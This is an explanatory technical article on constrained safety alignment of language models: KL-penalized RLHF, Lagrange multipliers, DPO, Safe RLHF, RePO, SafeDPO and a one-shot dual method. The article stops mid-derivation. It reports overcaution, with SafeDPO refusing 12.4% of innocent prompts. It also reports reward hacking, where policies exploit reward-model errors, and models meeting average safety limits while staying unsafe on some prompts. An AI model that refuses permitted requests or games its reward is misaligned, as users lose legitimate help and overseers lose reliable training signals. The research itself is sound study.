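# Solving for the safety multiplier before training: constrained language model alignment as a one-variable dual problem

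## Training a language model for helpfulness under a safety requirement

Constrained alignment trains a language model to respond as helpfully as possible while keeping the average safety of its responses above a required level. The two aims conflict on many prompts, so the training objective has to weigh one against the other, and the trained model depends heavily on the weight. Early methods adjusted the weight during training. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead found it before training. Their objective also penalizes moving away from the starting model, and with this penalty, the right weight for a single safety requirement minimizes a convex function of one variable. A developer can estimate this function from scored samples.

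### Policies, rewards and preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sampling one token after another from a prompt $x$ produces a response $y$, and the probability $\pi(y|x)$ of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The alignment literature calls the model a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a map from situations to distributions over actions. Training for helpfulness or safety usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. This supervised fine-tuned model is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

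The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how helpful a response is, and the safety score $g(x,y)$ measures how safe it is. Higher is better for both. A toy example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, is enough to follow most of the mathematics. The prompt might be a question that touches on something dangerous, where A is a full answer, B is a careful partial answer and C is a flat refusal.

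| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $r$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | +1 |

The reference model's average reward here is 1.3 and its average safety score is 0.

For real models nobody can write such a table down. The reward and the safety score are neural networks, usually language models with a single number as output, and developers fit them to human comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. The link between picks and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

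$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. In the toy case, A's reward exceeds B's by 1, so an annotator who judges helpfulness picks A with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$. An annotator who judges safety follows the same formula with $g$ in place of $r$ and picks B over A with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$.

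To fit a reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse, inferring rewards from recorded choices. Given many pairs with a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected response $y_-$, the developer searches for the network weights that make those choices most probable, which means minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-))$. This loss depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding to $r$ any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes no predicted choice, so comparisons determine how much better one response is than another but not the absolute level of reward.

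In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used separate functions and labels for helpfulness and harmlessness because the two can conflict. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed response is more helpful but a refusal is more harmless, and an annotator who must pick one winner has to decide alone which quality matters more. The team had crowdworkers rank the two qualities separately. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% when annotators gave a single overall ranking. From these labels the team trained a reward model and a *cost model*, which is a safety score with its sign reversed. They also had each response labelled safe or unsafe, and used these labels to set the cost model's zero at the border between the two groups, which they could not have done with comparisons alone.

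These scores are rough. In the first round of that work, the reward model's rankings matched the annotators' on 78% of held-out pairs, and the cost model's matched on 74%.

### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A policy that maximizes an imperfect reward will eventually exploit the reward's errors. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) show this on a small scale. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday dialogues, and rewarded it on one automatic measure at a time, such as how closely its reply matched the one in the dataset. As the reward increased, a separate evaluation score, based on measures of text quality and diversity that were not part of the reward, first rose and then fell.

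The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two probabilities when the responses come from the trained policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

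It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when $\pi$ often gives responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ almost never gives, and it is infinite if $\pi$ gives a response that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rules out. Subtracting $\beta$ times this quantity from the reward gives the standard objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big], \qquad \beta>0.$$

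With $\beta = 1$ in the toy case, the reference model has no penalty and scores 1.3. A policy that always gives A gets a reward of 2 but has a penalty of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so it scores 1.31, barely more than the reference model. A policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a reward of 1.75, has a penalty of 0.20 and scores 1.55. The penalty thus favours making the high-reward response more likely over always giving it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as penalising the policy for raising the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference model.

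*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. The penalty takes little computation during training. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so implementations subtract $\beta(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token and add the reward model's score at the end of the response (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

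*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits how far a policy can follow a wrong reward but does not correct the reward. The same paper cites recent large-scale training of reasoning models that omits the penalty. In constrained alignment, increasing $\beta$ likewise does not correct a faulty safety score. The shortcut of Huang and colleagues relies on the penalty to give the best policy a closed form, so it requires $\beta > 0$ and does not carry over as it stands to training without the penalty.

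### A safety requirement and its price

Nothing in the objective so far concerns safety. In the toy case the policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 has an average safety score of −0.6, down from the reference model's 0, because the most helpful response is also the unsafe one. The remedy is to keep the objective and add a constraint. Huang and colleagues ask for a rise of at least $b$, the margin, in the average safety score over the reference model:

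$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\pi}\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\\ \text{subject to}\;\; & \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \ge b.\end{aligned}$$

All averages here are taken over both prompts and responses. Other papers limit the average cost instead of using the margin. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still starts from that version and lists several recent variants, including one that requires the limit to hold with high confidence.

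The classical tool for a problem of this kind is a Lagrange multiplier, a number $\lambda \ge 0$ that turns the constraint into a term of the objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many units of reward one unit of safety is worth. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the terms with $b$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the bracket are constants, and the problem becomes ordinary RLHF with the combined reward $r + \lambda g$. In the toy case, $\lambda = 1$ gives A a combined reward of $2 - 1 = 1$, B $1 + 1 = 2$ and C $0 + 1 = 1$. B therefore has the highest combined reward at $\lambda = 1$, while A has the highest at $\lambda = 0$. A and B tie at $\lambda = 0.5$.

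If the safety multiplier is too low, the best policy for the combined reward misses the required margin, and if it is too high, the policy exceeds the margin and gives up more helpfulness than necessary. The multiplier that fits the requirement, $\lambda^*$, is also the rate at which the best attainable objective falls as the requirement tightens. Raising $b$ by 0.01 lowers that objective by about $0.01\,\lambda^*$ in units of reward. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise interprets the optimal multipliers as the sensitivity of the optimum to its constraints. If the most helpful policy already exceeds the required margin, $\lambda^*$ is zero.

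### Fitting a model to preferences directly

For a fixed $\lambda$, a developer still has to train a model on the combined reward. The older method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. It repeatedly samples responses from the current model, scores them, and changes the weights in steps of limited size to make high-scoring responses more probable. The repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and researchers commonly report that PPO is unstable and sensitive to its settings.

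Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model. It works on a fixed set of response pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected member, and minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_+,y_-)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-|x)}\right)\right],$$

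where $\theta$ stands for the network weights. This is the loss for fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model with one substitution. In the place of the reward stands $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, a measure of how much more probable the trained model makes a response than the reference model does. The loss is small when training has raised the preferred response, relative to the reference, by more than the rejected one.

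At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and each pair contributes $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. Suppose training then doubles the probability of $y_+$ and halves that of $y_-$. With $\beta = 1$, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes $\log 4$, $\sigma$ becomes 0.8, and the pair's loss falls to 0.22. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the model strongly away from the reference model for much longer. A small $\beta$ therefore permits large departures, as it does in the RLHF objective.

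Each gradient step raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones, with more weight on the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Showing that minimizing the DPO loss gives the policy that maximizes a KL-penalized reward requires an argument through the closed-form optimum. DPO is attractive in practice because it turns alignment into supervised learning on a stored dataset.

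### Safe RLHF and the moving multiplier

None of this tells a developer what $\lambda$ should be. Dai and colleagues let the training run find it. They had wanted every response to satisfy the cost limit, judged that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and settled for a limit on average cost. Their algorithm, Safe RLHF, then alternates between two updates. A PPO step changes the model to improve a weighted mixture of reward and cost, with the current $\lambda$ as the weight on cost. The multiplier then moves according to

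$$\log\lambda_{k+1} = \log\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where $J_C$ is a moving average of how far the model's cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ is a step size. The first training run started from $\lambda = 1$ with $\alpha = 0.01$. If average cost stood 5 units above the limit, one update would lift the price of safety from 1 to about 1.05. When cost drops below the limit, $J_C$ turns negative and the price comes down.

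The team ran three rounds of this training, starting from Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Each round also introduced new prompts, human labels and score models, so the moving multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with constant weights on cost of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared the responses. Dai and colleagues conclude that the balance should shift during training. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they tried only seven weights, and an untested one between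 1 and 5 might have matched Safe RLHF.

The moving multiplier also has drawbacks. The combined reward keeps changing during training, so the model is never fully trained for any single $\lambda$, and each update to $\lambda$ is based on a half-trained model. A developer can avoid this by training to completion at each value of $\lambda$, but then needs a full training run for every value. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) do this with DPO in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. For the current $\lambda$, they relabel all the response pairs according to the combined reward, fit a model to the new labels, measure its average cost, adjust $\lambda$, and repeat.

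Their results show how much the choice of $\lambda$ matters. With a cost limit of 0, a Llama 2 model trained at $\lambda = 1$ reached an average reward of 2.90 and an average cost of −9.47, far below the limit. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the reward was 4.26 and the cost was −0.58, which still met the limit. The higher $\lambda$ lowered the reward by 1.36 for safety beyond what the limit required, and finding this out took separate training runs.

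Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a small game to show why convergence is difficult. One player picks a number $u$ to make the product $uv$ large, the other picks $v$ to make it small, and the solution is $u = v = 0$. If both players take small gradient steps at the same time, $u$ changes by $+\alpha v$ and $v$ by $-\alpha u$, and the pair spirals away from the solution. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1.64 in a hundred steps. The average of the positions can still converge, and the standard theory for methods of this family covers only that average. Moskovitz and colleagues, who learn several multipliers at once in a similar way, acknowledge the same limit on their guarantees. This limit matters in practice because developers deploy the last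 model, and using an average over policies instead would mean storing many snapshots and drawing one at random for each response.

It is unclear how closely the toy game resembles real training, because it lacks the KL penalty that damps the policy's side of the motion. The swings in published multiplier curves are also fairly mild. In a short run of 20 training steps in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), the multiplier rises while cost exceeds the threshold and falls when cost is below it, as the update rule should make it do. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that iterative methods that update the model and multiplier together often fail to converge, so a developer with one expensive run has no assurance that it will stop at a good point.

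The costs of both approaches have one source, which is that the search for $\lambda$ goes through the training of the model. Huang and colleagues asked whether it has to. Could one find the multiplier first, and then train the model a single time on an objective that stays fixed? They answer yes, with a procedure in two stages:

1. Stage one: sample responses from the reference model and store their scores $r$ and $g$.
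2. Stage one: minimize a convex function of $\lambda \ge 0$ over the stored scores, which gives the estimate $\hat\lambda$.
3. Stage two: label response pairs at random from a Bradley-Terry model of the combined reward $r + \hat\lambda g$.
4. Stage two: fit the language model once to these labels with the DPO loss.

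## What the safety constraint requires

The safety constraint, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\ge b$, compares the average safety scores of the trained policy and the reference model on the same prompts.

In the three-response example, A scores −1 and both B and C score +1, so a policy that gives A with probability $p$ has an average score of $1-2p$. The reference model's average is 0, so with $b = 0.5$ the policy may give A at most a quarter of the time.

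How much the constraint requires depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose nine prompts in ten are innocuous, and all plausible answers to them have about the same safety score. The whole rise in the average score then has to come from the remaining tenth, so a margin of 1 requires scores on those prompts to rise by 10 on average.

### Margins and thresholds

Safe RLHF and many later methods set an absolute threshold instead, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]\ge\bar b$. For a given safety score $g$, the reference model's average is a constant, so the two forms allow the same policies when $b=\bar b-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]$.

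Shifting the safety score can change the effect of a threshold on the trained policy's average, but not the effect of a required margin over the reference model's average. Let $f(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and replace $g$ with $g+f$. Both policies answer the same prompts, so both averages change by $\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)]$ and the difference between them stays the same. In the three-response example, adding 5 to every safety score raises the reference model's average from 0 to 5, so a threshold of 0.5 no longer restricts anything, while a margin of 0.5 still limits A's probability to a quarter.

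Comparisons cannot reveal such a shift, so two safety models can predict every annotator's choice equally well and still differ by an arbitrary $f(x)$. A threshold of 0 would then mean something different for each model. Huang and colleagues prefer margins partly for this reason and partly because the margin form allows a version of their method that uses only preference data.

A safety threshold requires extra labels to fix the zero point of the safety score. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, explain how the safe/unsafe labels used in Safe RLHF do this. They treat the label "unsafe" as a judgement that a response is more harmful than an imaginary response to the same prompt whose cost is exactly zero. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability of that label as $\sigma(c(x,y))$, where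 the cost $c$ is the safety score with its sign reversed. Response A has cost 1, so an annotator would call it unsafe about 73% of the time.

Margins do not require these labels, but they measure only improvement over the reference model. If the reference model is very unsafe, a rise of 1 can leave most of its harmful responses in place. To know how safe the resulting model is, a developer still needs an anchored score or a separate evaluation.

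### Which margins are possible

A negative margin allows average safety to fall by a limited amount, but it can still restrict the policy. With no safety requirement and $\beta = 1$, the best policy in the three-response example gives A with probability 0.78 and has an average safety score of −0.57. A margin of −0.3 therefore limits the probability of A to 0.65, while a margin of −0.6 has no effect. Huang and colleagues' experiments use eight margins, from −1.4 to 5.4.

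There is also a largest attainable margin. The KL penalty is infinite for any response that the reference model rules out, so the safest usable policy always gives the safest response that the reference model can produce:

$$b_{\max}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{y:\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)>0} g(x,y)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g].$$

In the three-response example this is $1-0=1$, which a policy reaches by never giving A. A real model has too many possible responses to search them all, but sampling several for each prompt and taking the safest gives a rough lower estimate.

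Huang and colleagues assume *strict feasibility* (Slater's condition), which means that some policy must exceed the margin, not just equal it. This assumption guarantees strong duality, so the constrained problem and the search for a multiplier have the same optimal value. Strict feasibility holds for every negative margin, because the reference model already exceeds it. It also holds for a margin of zero if the safety score varies among the responses to some prompts.

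At $b = 1$ the example violates the assumption. The constrained problem still has a solution, which splits all the probability between B and C. No finite multiplier produces it, because any finite penalty leaves A with some probability. The required multiplier is about 2.1 at $b = 0.9$ and 3.3 at $b = 0.99$, and grows without limit as $b$ approaches 1. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* notes that the best multiplier need not be finite and searches only up to a preset maximum.

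### One price for every prompt

The constraint applies to the average change in safety, so a policy can meet it while becoming less safe on some prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and the margin is 1. If safety rises by 3 on one prompt and falls by 1 on the other, the average change is $(3-1)/2 = 1$, and the policy meets the constraint even though its answers to half the prompts it receives have become less safe.

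Perfect training can produce this. Suppose one user asks for a joke about a colleague, and another asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. For each prompt, the reference model gives a guarded answer half the time and an unguarded one otherwise, and the guarded answer scores 8 points higher on safety. On the joke prompt, the guarded answer earns only 2 units less reward, because a kind joke is nearly as good as a cruel one. On the cleaning prompt, it earns 4.5 units less, because the user loses most of the information.

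At $\lambda = 0.5$, the 8 points of safety are worth 4 units of reward. The kind joke gives up less reward than that and the guarded cleaning answer gives up more, so the best policy gives the kind joke and the unguarded cleaning answer more often than their alternatives. With $\beta = 1$ and two equally likely starting responses, the best policy gives the safer one with probability $\sigma(8\lambda-d)$, where $d$ is the reward lost by choosing it.

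| Prompt | Reward given up, $d$ | Probability of guarded answer | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 2 | 0.5 → 0.88 | +3.0 |
| Cleaning products | 4.5 | 0.5 → 0.38 | −1.0 |

A single multiplier sets the same trade-off between reward and safety for every prompt. The optimum therefore improves safety wherever doing so gives up the least reward, much as a cap on emissions with tradable permits concentrates the cuts in the factories that can make them most cheaply. The multiplier still limits the drop in safety for the cleaning answers, which would average 3.9 instead of 1.0 with no safety requirement.

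A developer could require a rise of 1 on each prompt separately. That takes two multipliers, about 0.31 for the joke and 0.63 for the cleaning products. The separate requirements also lower the average objective from 1.34 to 1.19 if the guarded answers have a reward of 0. With thousands of prompts, the developer would need thousands of multipliers and would have none for a prompt that first appears after training.

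How much the fall on the cleaning prompt matters depends on the starting score. The margin counts a drop from 10 to 9 the same as a drop from 0.5 to −0.5, but on an anchored scale the first may be harmless, while the second turns acceptable answers into unsafe ones.

### Safety compensation

Peng and colleagues call this kind of offsetting "safety compensation" and list Huang and colleagues' formulation among those where it can occur. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of 0, even though the second response is unsafe.

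To fix this, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) counts only the harmful part of the cost, $\max(c,0)$. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, so the average is 2.5 and the violation is visible. RePO splits each training batch by the sign of the cost. Safe responses contribute only their reward to the update, while unsafe ones contribute a weighted mixture of reward and cost. The weight on cost grows as long as any unsafe responses appear, up to a preset maximum, and never decreases.

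One experiment started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under the average constraint made it no safer, while training with the rectified cost reduced the number of unsafe responses. RePO was also compared with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for safety and helpfulness in sequence. A response counts as safe here if a cost model scores it at or below zero.

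| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

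The Safe RLHF rows show that compensation happens in practice. On Alpaca-7B the average cost is far below zero, yet more than 9% of the responses are unsafe. The evidence for the remedy is less clear, because RePO also reached a lower average cost in both comparisons, so a stricter limit on the average might have closed part of the gap. SACPO's Llama model missed the limit, with an average cost above zero, so its unsafe responses are not evidence of compensation. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, also ranked RePO above Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B it rated 72.0% of RePO's responses safe, against 51.2% for Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues did not test Huang and colleagues' method.

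A single multiplier can handle a rectified cost if the developer tolerates a small amount of it. The requirement $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\max(c,0)]\le\varepsilon$ still limits an average, with $-\max(c,0)$ in place of $g$, so for $\varepsilon>0$ the same mathematics applies whenever some policy stays strictly below the limit. At $\varepsilon=0$, no policy can. Peng and colleagues likewise note that their strict constraint is likely to fail Slater's condition, and they describe their $\lambda$ as a growing penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier.

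This substitution prevents very safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, but it has two drawbacks. It loses the invariance to shifts, because $\max(c,0)$ depends on where zero lies. The limit also still applies to all prompts together, so if a developer caps the overall share of unsafe responses at 2% and a tenth of all prompts are dangerous, up to 20% of the answers to dangerous prompts can be unsafe.

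### A limit on every response

The strictest requirement is that the policy never gives an unsafe response, so $c(x,y)\le 0$ for every response with positive probability. Dai and colleagues started from this requirement but relaxed it to a constraint on the average of $c$. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) return to the strict requirement and find that it also has a closed-form solution. They set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity and leave the other rewards unchanged. The best policy then gives unsafe responses zero probability and weights the safe ones by reward as usual. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, it gives B with probability 0.80 and C with probability 0.20.

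To train towards this policy, Kim and colleagues edit the preference data. If annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, the method swaps the labels. If both responses are unsafe, it drops the pair. They then run DPO on the edited data, with no score models and no multiplier to tune. An optional margin term can further discourage unsafe responses.

The proof assumes that the reference model gives a safe response with probability at least $\delta>0$ on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this mild, since a refusal is always possible. Their proof also shows how close a finite penalty comes. If every unsafe response loses a fixed amount $C$ of reward, the best policy's probability of an unsafe response is at most $\varepsilon$ on every prompt once

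$$C\;\ge\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})+\beta\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}+\beta\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the three-response example, the rewards span a range of 2 and $\delta = 0.5$, so a penalty of 6.6 is enough for $\varepsilon = 1\%$, and 8.9 is enough for 0.1%. The penalty $C$ is a single multiplier on the label "unsafe". The developer can approximate a limit on every response as closely as they like by raising $C$, but the approximation becomes exact only as $C$ goes to infinity.

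A very large multiplier on the graded score $g$ would keep pushing the policy towards the highest safety score available, even among responses that are all acceptable. By contrast, a penalty on the unsafe label leaves the choice among safe responses to the reward.

In practice, a trained network cannot reduce the probability of an unsafe response to exactly zero, because it gives every possible token some probability. In a human evaluation on 100 test questions, SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and Safe RLHF scored 0.932. The difference was larger on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with innocent ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO answered 100% of the unsafe prompts harmlessly, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF. But SafeDPO also fully or partly refused 12.4% of the innocent prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 3.2%. Kim and colleagues attribute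 SafeDPO's refusals to the strictness of the constraint.

### A limit on the worst responses

Requirements on the tail of the distribution fall between the average and the strict limit. The usual measure is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. In the three-response example, a policy that gives A a quarter of the time meets the margin of 0.5, but its worst quarter of responses consists entirely of A and averages −1, the same as the reference model's. To raise the average of the worst quarter to 0.5, the policy can give A at most 6.25% of the time.

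Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use a formula that turns this measure into a maximum over a threshold $\eta$. Applied to the safety score, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(g)=\max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max(\eta-g,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the bracket is the average of a transformed score. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\eta = 1$, for example, A scores −7 and both B and C score +1. One multiplier on these scores is enough. But the best $\eta$ marks the edge of the policy's own tail, so it changes with the policy, as *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) notes for the corresponding measure of cost. A tail requirement over all prompts together therefore needs two numbers, $\lambda$ and $\eta$. A developer could solve the one-variable problem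 for many values of $\eta$ and keep the best result, still without training a model. If each prompt has its own tail, each also needs its own $\eta$. Liu, Wu and colleagues, who maximize the tail average of the KL-penalized reward and set no safety limit, train a second network to predict $\eta$ for each prompt.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the entire cost distributions of the trained policy and the reference model. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and measure the gap at each rank. Their constraint requires the improvements, added up over all ranks, to reach a set amount, and a weighting can make the costliest ranks count most. The sum leaves out ranks where the trained policy has higher costs than the reference model, so a policy can meet the constraint even if it is worse at some ranks. Their guarantee of lower risk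 holds in full only if no such ranks remain, which they say is typically close to true near the end of training.

Their method still has a single multiplier, but it no longer multiplies a fixed score. The credit for a response depends on where its cost falls among the costs of the current policy's responses, so it changes as training proceeds. A developer therefore cannot write down an equivalent of the combined reward $r+\lambda g$ beforehand, and the method has to update $\lambda$ during training.

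In tests on a three-billion-parameter model, the variant that weights only the tail gave safe responses 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. Its tail costs were lower than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost was higher and it won fewer comparisons on helpfulness. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the variant's responses less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of cases and more harmful in 24.9%. Those rates varied by seven or eight percentage points across three training runs, so this comparison does not establish an advantage on unfamiliar prompts.

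## From the closed-form optimal policy to a problem in one variable

When the constraint limits only the average safety score, the combined reward of a response depends on $\lambda$ but not on the policy being trained. For any fixed $\lambda$, a formula therefore gives the best policy, $\pi_\lambda$. Substituting $\pi_\lambda$ into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, the dual function $D(\lambda)$. The $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimizes $D$ gives the policy that solves the constrained problem, so a developer can choose the multiplier before training anything.

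The formulas are shorter with the margin folded into the safety score:

$$h(x,y) = g(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] - b, \qquad L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r+\lambda h] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A positive $h$ means that a response scores above the average the constraint requires. In the three-response example with $b = 0.5$, $h$ is −1.5 for A and 0.5 for B and C.

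### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

With $\lambda$ fixed, nothing in the Lagrangian links one prompt to another, so one can look for the best distribution over responses one prompt at a time. The candidate is the reference distribution with each probability multiplied by an exponential of the combined reward and then rescaled so that the total is one:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r+\lambda h}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

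To see that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the combined reward, which gives $r+\lambda h = \beta\log(\pi_\lambda/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_\lambda$. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt and collecting terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r+\lambda h] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda).$$

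Only the last term depends on $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_\lambda$ is the only maximizer and the maximum is $\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$. Any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_\lambda$. In the three-response example with no safety term, the maximum is 1.550. The policy with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 scores 1.547, and its divergence from $\pi_0$ is about 0.002.

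*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the same formula in the more usual way. It adds a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, and solves. The solution is unique because the KL term makes the objective strictly concave.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, call a distribution of this form *tilted*, a term from the theory of large deviations. The tilt moves probability towards responses with a high combined reward, and a smaller $\beta$ strengthens this effect. The constants inside $h$ cancel in the rescaling, so replacing $h$ with $g$ leaves $\pi_\lambda$ unchanged.

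In the example, the combined rewards at $\lambda = 1$ are 1, 2 and 1. Multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^1$, $e^2$ and $e^1$ gives weights of 1.36, 2.22 and 0.54, and dividing these by their sum gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13. At $\lambda = 0$, the same steps give probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04.

The formula describes the best policy but doesn't produce a model that can run. The normalizer $Z_\lambda(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and $\pi_\lambda$ scores whole responses, while a language model has to choose one token at a time. The normalizer cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can easily calculate how much more probable one should be than the other. Sampling from $\pi_\lambda$ is harder. One method is to draw $n$ responses from the reference model and keep the one with the highest reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar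 prove that this comes close to the tilted distribution for long responses, under simplifying assumptions about how tokens and rewards depend on each other. But in their result $n$ grows exponentially with the length of the response, so a developer who wants a model that is practical to run still has to train one.

### The dual function

Averaging $\beta\log Z_\lambda(x)$ over prompts gives the best value of the Lagrangian at each $\lambda$:

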